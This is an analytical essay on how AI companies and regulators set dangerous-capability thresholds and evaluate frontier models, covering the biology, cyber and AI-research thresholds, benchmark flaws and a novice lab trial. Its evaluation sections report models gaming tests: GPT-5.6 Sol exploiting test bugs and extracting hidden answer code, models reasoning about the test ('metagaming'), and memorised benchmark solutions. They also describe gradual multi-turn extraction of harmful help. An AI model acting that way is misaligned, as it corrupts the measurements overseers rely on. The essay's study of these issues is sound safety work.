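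The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic assumes people already have access to the best AI models of 2023, so a model only slightly more useful than those would look less dangerous under Anthropic's definition than under the other two.

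The policies differ more on cyber attacks. If OpenAI and Anthropic built equally good hacking models, OpenAI might have to stop development, while Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold to apply. Anthropic describes the policy as one part of its approach to safety, focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and the company can restrict hacking in other ways. But the two policies do not give developers or regulators a shared view of when a hacking model becomes too dangerous.

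According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring dangers to be measurable brings the narrowness of agreed tests into an otherwise broadly worded framework, because it excludes severe dangers that nobody can measure. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research areas for risks that are less well understood. It stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 revision, whereas Google has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it labels exploratory.

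#### Verdicts that depend on competitors

Google considers rival models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company has already released a similarly capable model with few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little danger. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic may use the same kind of argument, but if that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as the two executives, must approve the risk assessment.

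Judging a model by how much it adds to the help already available makes sense for a single release. If a would-be attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one model protects nobody. But if five companies each release a model because the others have, the public ends up with five sources of help, even though no company made a decision it considers dangerous. This approach also makes verdicts harder to predict. A model that scores 74 on the biology questions might need strong safeguards in March and weaker ones in June, with the same score on the same questions, because similar models came out in between.

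### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. In 2026 it treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic's decision at CB-1 rested only partly on tests. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the available biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one. High scores meant that Anthropic could no longer use the tests to argue that a model was safe, but they did not show that a novice could use it to make a weapon. Anthropic applied the protections anyway, as it had first done in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, when it said that it had not established whether the model was over the threshold. The scores gave Anthropic reason to worry, but it still had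 to judge whether it would be worse to restrict a safe model or to leave a dangerous one unprotected.

The definition of CB-2 is much more detailed. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "a small number" means roughly hundreds, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Two biologists who read this would at least picture the same team and weapon, which they could not do from the phrase "significant help".

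They could still disagree about a particular model, because the detail makes the question clearer but doesn't provide a way to answer it. The most direct test would be to have a team design such a weapon with the model's help, which nobody should do. Evaluators instead have to set harmless tasks that seem about as difficult, and then someone has to decide how much success on those tasks reveals about the real one.

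In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best specialist.

But the threshold had changed two weeks earlier. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the previous wording as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems close to that older threshold, and possibly over it. Anthropic described the change as a clarification and wrote on its policy page that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

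That explanation may well be right. Read literally, a threshold based on assistance might catch a model that only saved experts some time searching the literature. There is no evidence here that Anthropic revised the wording to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold. But the same company wrote the threshold, revised it and applied it within a few weeks, so outsiders have to take its motives on trust. Anthropic did at least record the change publicly, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it.

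If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed CB-2, less would change than one might expect. It plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and help policymakers prepare. It recommends much stronger security across the industry, enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse a model, but it does not promise to provide that security itself if its competitors do not.

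### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber ratings followed a rapid rise in test scores. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a prepared computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later. In response, OpenAI planned as though every new model could reach a High rating. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution.

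The framework sets no score at which a model counts as High. The exercise measures success on prepared puzzles, while the threshold is about whether a model removes bottlenecks for real attackers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and points out that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. That would be a serious danger, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold covers it.

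OpenAI announced its first possible Critical finding on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances by Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Based on these results, "in addition to expert assessments", OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Another assessor could in principle repeat the evaluations, but the expert assessments are harder to check because other experts might read the same results differently.

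Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, less than four weeks after the company had been unable to rule out this highest level.

Under the 2025 framework, a Critical finding halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 3 September, two days after the finding, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

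This could be consistent with the framework if the new safeguards were adequate. But OpenAI both designed and judged the safeguards while it was rewriting the framework that required them. According to the same review in 2025, it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards at the High level, and the problem is worse at Critical, where inadequate safeguards could allow greater harm. An outsider who had read the framework could have predicted that a Critical finding would bring tighter controls, but probably not that a release would follow within days.

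The Hugging Face breach shows another limit of OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which cover what a model can do but not what it tends to do. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the breach, and the company's earlier systems had been rated no higher than High. So the model that attacked an outside company was not the one with OpenAI's highest danger rating.

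### Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out

"Cannot rule out" is a useful finding when people dispute the evidence, because they can agree to add safeguards without agreeing that a model is dangerous. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C/L

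If going without safeguards could cause a loss 50 times their cost, a 2 per cent chance of that loss is enough to justify them. One biologist might put the chance at 5 per cent and another at 60 per cent, but both should want the safeguards. This is probably why precaution has worked fairly well for the lower thresholds, where the main response is to add filters and improve security.

The "cannot rule out" standard works less well when the response itself causes a large loss. If carrying on with development risks a loss only twice as large as the loss from stopping, then stopping is justified only when the chance of the larger loss exceeds 50 per cent. The two biologists then disagree again about what to do, and the standard does not help them, because both would accept "cannot rule out" as a description of the evidence.

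A company might also be tempted to use the phrase when acting on it is easy and to ask for proof when acting would be burdensome. OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence against this, since it made a precautionary finding at its highest level and then slowed its own work. But outsiders could detect such selective use more easily if a framework stated how likely a danger had to be before the company acted. Even rough figures, such as 5 per cent for filters and 30 per cent for a halt, would be more informative than the present wording.

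Precautionary findings also become less informative as models improve. Once a company cannot rule out the danger for any of its strong models, the finding, like a saturated test, no longer distinguishes between them. Debate then shifts to the next threshold or the quality of the safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold for AI research ability. But it said this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5's abilities.

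This is a good way to handle a disputed threshold, because people can compare a new model with a named older one more easily than they can decide whether the new model could do a researcher's job. The promise also applied whatever the company concluded about the threshold, so the company had less to gain from a favourable conclusion. Someone still had to decide what "clearly" meant, but for most new flagship models that should not be difficult.

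### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is more numerical than its weapons thresholds. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double the rate that would be expected without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic explains what doubling means with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Their effective resources grow by

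3 × 3 = 9 times

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so that they grow by

9 × 9 = 81 times

The company had to add some of this explanation later. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much output from each researcher. The second is a much lower threshold, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

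In November 2026 the question became practical. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that METR, the evaluation nonprofit, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The figure resembles the threshold but is based on a different comparison. METR compared the pace with the previous year's, when AI may already have been speeding up the work. If so, twice that pace would be more than twice the rate without AI. However, a company can develop systems faster without their abilities improving at the same rate.

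Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article that relies on a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before it listed on the stock market. The article is weak evidence of what the company concluded. But the METR finding shows that putting a number in a threshold reduces disagreement without ending it, because people also have to agree on the starting point and on what they are counting.

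A model that crosses this threshold can trigger external review. If the public version of its risk report leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

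### What the public rules fix

Governments could remove some of this discretion by writing thresholds or tests into law. So far they have mostly required companies to have a process and let them decide what it contains.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act asks for evaluation protocols that are both "standardised" and "state of the art". These requirements can conflict, because a test that has been through a standards body may be several years old. Until there is a harmonised standard for the most capable general-purpose models, developers can rely on the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that do not follow the code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

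The code's safety chapter is the most demanding of the public rules on evaluation. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other serious risks that their model might create, and run open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour.

Evaluations under the code must be reproducible and have both internal validity (the result is scientifically sound within the test itself) and external validity (the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test). The biology questions could easily be reproducible and internally valid. To show external validity, a developer would have to explain why a score of 61 on written questions was informative about hands-on help in a laboratory. The code thus requires the developer to address the weakness of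 an agreed test, which is an advantage over simply requiring the test.

The code leaves the hardest choice, how much risk to accept, to the companies. Signatories define their own risk levels, which must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies could both follow the code carefully and accept different amounts of risk.

The code can still widen what a company examines. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the code and California's law. The code requires OpenAI to assess harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk the company dropped from its own framework.

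California's SB 53 is more specific about the harm than about the tests. It defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, but they choose the framework's thresholds and tests themselves. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and a separate document covers the legal definition.

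| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers must evaluate the most capable models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce serious risks | Which protocols are standardised and up to date |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Four risks to assess, a search for others, and valid, reproducible evaluations | Where each company sets its risk levels, and what risk is acceptable |
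| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The thresholds, tests and safeguards in the framework |
| California SB 813 (as proposed in 2025) | State-approved private bodies would certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits | The criteria each body would use |
| California AB 1405 (as proposed in 2025) | AI auditors would enrol with the state, and people could report misconduct | What a good audit of a model involves |
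| Illinois SB 315 | Independent compliance audits from 2028, with published summaries | Whether the policy that the auditor checks is strong enough |
| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | How strict the controls are, and what happens to a company that ignores them |

None of these seven rules contains anything like the limit of 70. Legislators seem to have reached agreement as evaluators did, by settling who must write things down and who must check them. That is sensible while the science is uncertain, but the rules cover paperwork at length and give a developer little basis for judging whether its model is too dangerous to release.

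SB 813 would have come closest to the presumption discussed earlier. But under it, developers could pick a lenient certifier, just as they could pick a lenient auditor. AB 1405 would help somewhat by making auditors easier to identify and complain about, and the two bills would work better together than either would alone.

#### Findings that lead to nothing

Most of the rules also do not specify what a company must do when an outsider finds a danger. The Belfer Center study, which found few public company responses to serious findings, also examined government responses. Of 1,120 findings, it classed 211 as identifying a possible safety hazard in a particular developer's model, based on the kinds of danger that companies' own frameworks cover. It found that policymakers had taken up 40 of these (19 per cent) and that only one case led to binding action.

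One binding action is very little for hazards of a kind the companies themselves consider serious, even though governments can't pass a law for every finding and some of the 211 were probably minor. The study compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

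A duty to respond to evaluators' findings would be a good candidate for early agreement. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model corrects novices' failed experiments. A rule could give the company 30 days to publish what it has changed or why it has changed nothing, with sensitive details going only to the regulator. Nobody would have to agree beforehand on whether the help was significant. The company would have to take a position, and others could then judge its reasons.

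### Whether broad wording let companies change course

Anthropic built its original policy, from September 2023, on if-then commitments, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in use in May 2025 allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Otherwise, Anthropic would hold the model back and, if necessary, pause training.

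In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. In some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it now commits to delaying its own until it can make a strong safety argument. In that case, the commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for revising its safety pledge. First, it argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Second, the thresholds had turned out to be too ambiguous, especially in biology, to serve as red lines that could persuade the public or other companies. Third, Anthropic had hoped that policies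 like its own would become industry norms or inform laws, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company cited the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

The company could make the change because its policy was voluntary, not because the wording was broad. It removed a fairly firm promise by publishing a new document, and it could have removed a limit of 70 in the same way. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change, because a developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

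The wording of the biology threshold made it impossible to say for certain whether a model had crossed it, so the promise was hard for Anthropic to apply and hard for anyone else to enforce. A rival could not tell from a test result when it was time to pause. If several companies had accepted the same measurable limit, the first to exceed it would have faced much more pressure to stop, and the others would have known what they were expected to match.

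Precise promises also make small failures visible. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's best performance. Nobody would have noticed the delay if the policy had only called for "timely" evaluations. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. The change may have produced better evaluations, but it also meant that the company had loosened a precise rule after failing to meet it.

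Critics have focused on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the company for announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future cooperation between companies and governments harder. In a second post, thezvi describes the new policy as a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because it rests on "strong arguments" and the company can alter it at any time. This seems right about the core of the policy, but outsiders can check whether the company keeps its promises to publish risk reports every three to six months and to commission a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures.

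The new policy also includes a list of public safety goals, on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to build an internal method for getting past its filters against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. Comparing two sets of findings is a reasonably clear test, but Anthropic set the goal, compared the findings and announced the success itself. The result would be more convincing if someone else had repeated the comparison.

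Flexible wording can also allow caution. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and was moving the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular danger. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company might extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. Anthropic's old policy tied a pause to a threshold that nobody could measure well. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, and under the new policy it paused because its leaders thought it wise.

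The company deserves credit for that, but other developers and the public could not have planned around it, and different leaders might have decided otherwise. Amodei seems to accept this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on using AI to improve itself. Business Today reports that he also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or release of models that fail safety requirements, because he thinks voluntary commitments are not enough.

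One of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The length of the wait is easy to check, so that part of the rule would be predictable and easy to enforce. But a regulator would also have to decide which models were "much more capable", and a company in a hurry would have an incentive to argue that its new model was only a little better than the last.

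## What each choice has cost in testing

The fixed tests that companies and regulators use to judge new models can contain mistakes, go out of date, or give different scores under different settings. Broader methods, such as trials with novices, are slow and expensive, and their results can be too uncertain to act on.

Most of the detailed evidence about fixed tests comes from general tests of coding and puzzle-solving, so it applies to biological weapons only by analogy. The best evidence about wider methods comes from a laboratory trial directly about biology.

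### Mistakes in two popular coding tests

SWE-bench Verified was once about as close to an agreed test as AI had. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers across the industry reported their scores on it. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real change to open-source software. A model reads a description of what needs fixing and writes code, which passes if it satisfies automatic checks that the model can't see. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500, with three engineers reviewing each candidate.

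In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether this was due to the models or the problems. OpenAI took 138 problems, 27.6 per cent of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. Most often, the checks required a detail that the description did not include, such as a particular function name. In other problems, they covered features that the description omitted.

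The share of faulty problems in the whole test is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of all 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models may have had very little room left to improve.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required an option that the description did not explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning included information about that option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems, so those problems were evidently in their training data.

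OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of all the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

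The best pass rate had reached 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. The engineers' count leaves at most 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had checks so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. Models may have passed others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the records of past changes to the software.

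We can't estimate from these audits how many mistakes a biology test contains, but developers would have less incentive to find them. OpenAI examined the first coding test when scores had nearly stopped rising, and it stood to benefit from finding that its models were better than they looked. A developer whose model does badly on a test of biological danger has no such incentive. If the answer key were wrong for 16 per cent of the biology questions, and a model that would otherwise score 74 got no marks on those, it would score about 62 and fall below the limit of 70. A regulator or a rival would have to look for such mistakes. That is easier when the questions are public, but then models can learn them in training.

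### How soon the scores stop being useful

Even a test without mistakes may not stay useful for long. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a January 2025 article in Transformer, gives an early example from biology. LAB-Bench, a set of tasks about biological research, came out in July 2024. By September, two months later, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on correcting faulty laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79 per cent. These figures are old and cover only one part of one test. A committee that had started turning LAB-Bench into an ISO standard in July 2024 could still be drafting it at the end of 2026.

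The figures for cyber tests are more recent. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists OpenAI's own results from the launch of its Astra model in September 2026. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier that summer. On ExploitGym, the score rose only from 30.3 to 42.4 per cent. Within a few months, then, ExploitBench could no longer measure improvement, though ExploitGym still could. A regulator that had chosen ExploitBench would have needed to replace it almost at once.

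A saturated test can still show that every new model needs safeguards, but developers can no longer cite low scores as an argument for release. According to Transformer, companies had implicitly relied on those scores, assuming that a model that failed a biology quiz was unlikely to be able to help build a weapon. Once models pass the quiz, a company has to show that its safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm. Transformer described tests of such safeguards as rudimentary and unstandardised, and the government institutes' best-practice document of July 2026 still did not cover those tests.

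### One test, several answers

METR, an evaluation nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

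The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
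|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The usual rule measures how much work people could get from the model within the rules. But it treats a model that cheated as though it could not have done the task honestly, so it may underestimate the model's ability. Counting the cheating attempts as successes probably overestimates it, because a model can find an answer in a hidden file without being able to write the software. Leaving them out gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

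A developer can look up METR's usual rule beforehand, so the scoring is fairly predictable. It is harder to predict how much a model will cheat and how much of the cheating METR will detect. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect the rate of cheating. The usual rule would be difficult to defend in a test of hacking, because a model that breaks into a test's hidden files has shown some of the skill the assessors are looking for.

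METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on expert judgement instead. From other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR said it had not changed its conclusions as a result.

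#### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for Astra of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

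ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for every company's models. With this harness, a model can write notes and carry them forward, but its private reasoning is not kept between requests. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

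Memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result on the Standard harness. Its 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

ARC Prize has a good reason to report both. The Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The other is usually more relevant for dangerous abilities, because an attacker would use the model in whatever way worked best. A law that limited scores on the biology questions would therefore have to specify the harness too.

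People also lose track of which score is which. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement was about 55 points instead of 92.

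### What single questions and refusal counts miss

The tests discussed so far measure ability, but other fixed tests measure how a model behaves when someone asks for something harmful. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers these tests. It defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how likely and how severe the harm would be. It states the question as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

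The simplest safety test sends a model one harmful request at a time and counts how often it refuses. Anthropic objects to relying on this count because a model that refused every question about suicide would get an excellent score. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that "when a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

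A test might contain 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests about biology. Suppose one model refuses 98 of the harmful requests and 60 of the harmless ones, while a second refuses 95 and 5. The first scores higher if only harmful requests count, but it would be of little use to a medical student. Whether it is the better model depends on how bad the second model's three extra harmful answers are, which refusal rates don't measure. If those answers are about spreading a disease, they might well outweigh the inconvenience of the first model's extra refusals.

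Anthropic's other objection is that people often extract harmful information gradually. A model can handle the first message well and still give an inappropriate answer by the fifth. Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user presents a romance scam as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but the whole conversation can reveal an intent to target vulnerable people. To test for this, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the answers, and the model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

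Testing a model in conversation with a simulated user should catch problems that single questions miss, but the result depends on how long the conversations are. A model with a 2 per cent chance of failing at each reply will fail at least once in about 10 per cent of conversations with five replies and 33 per cent of those with twenty. The simulated user also takes the conversation in a different direction each time. Two assessors would have to agree on the length, the number of repetitions and the model playing the user before they could compare their results. They might also need to agree on a judge, since companies often use AI models to grade the conversations. Anthropic says such a judge may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful information follows.

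The paper's examples show how simple tests can mislead, but there are too few of them to show how often this happens. Some evidence also suggests that fixed tests of behaviour remain partly useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that were prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, so the test underestimated how often they would do so. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still ranked them roughly correctly.

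A customer choosing between two models needs only a correct ranking, but a regulator with a fixed limit also needs the measured level to be right. OpenAI adds that scenarios that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so even the ranking may become unreliable unless someone keeps improving the scenarios.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A trial with people can directly measure how much AI helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could also be used to make a weapon. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

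The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could plausibly have been between about 2 and 17 per cent.

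Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual level of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

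Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. The main result does not quite support this, because a ratio of 2.62 would be a substantial increase. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

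The trial shows that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice. The researchers had chosen models that did well on relevant biology benchmarks, and other work had found that leading models beat experts on some of these. A regulator with a limit of 70 on such a test might have flagged all the chosen models, but in the laboratory they made no clear difference to whether novices finished.

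#### Why it cannot settle the question for later models

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Hong and colleagues measured whether novices using mid-2025 models finished certain tasks within eight weeks. Claims about a model released a year later need more evidence.

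The reasons for failure make this especially uncertain. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so a later model that stopped making those mistakes could help much more. But novices might still lack the practical skill to finish, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People may also get better at using AI. The AI group was further along at most stages, so it might have pulled ahead with more time, which a determined attacker would have.

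Timing is a problem even for a much larger trial. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time the results came out the following February, developers had released newer models. Such a trial can become outdated as quickly as a question set can become saturated, and it costs far more to repeat.

#### Making trials comparable

Researchers who run such trials also lack a common method. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that they do not agree on what "uplift" means. RAND, a research organisation, counts any improvement in people's performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute focuses on harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model. Two trials could therefore both report "uplift" but measure different things.

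*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for designing and judging trials. It recommends keeping the same version of the model throughout, since companies often update their models, and watching for people in the comparison group who use AI anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops they supplied, but four of the 76 people in their comparison group still reported occasionally using AI to study. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions.

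The guidelines also set a stricter statistical significance threshold for new claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would prevent some false alarms, but it would make trials more expensive, because detecting the same doubling would take about 540 people in each group instead of 320. On the same budget, a trial would be more likely to miss a real danger.

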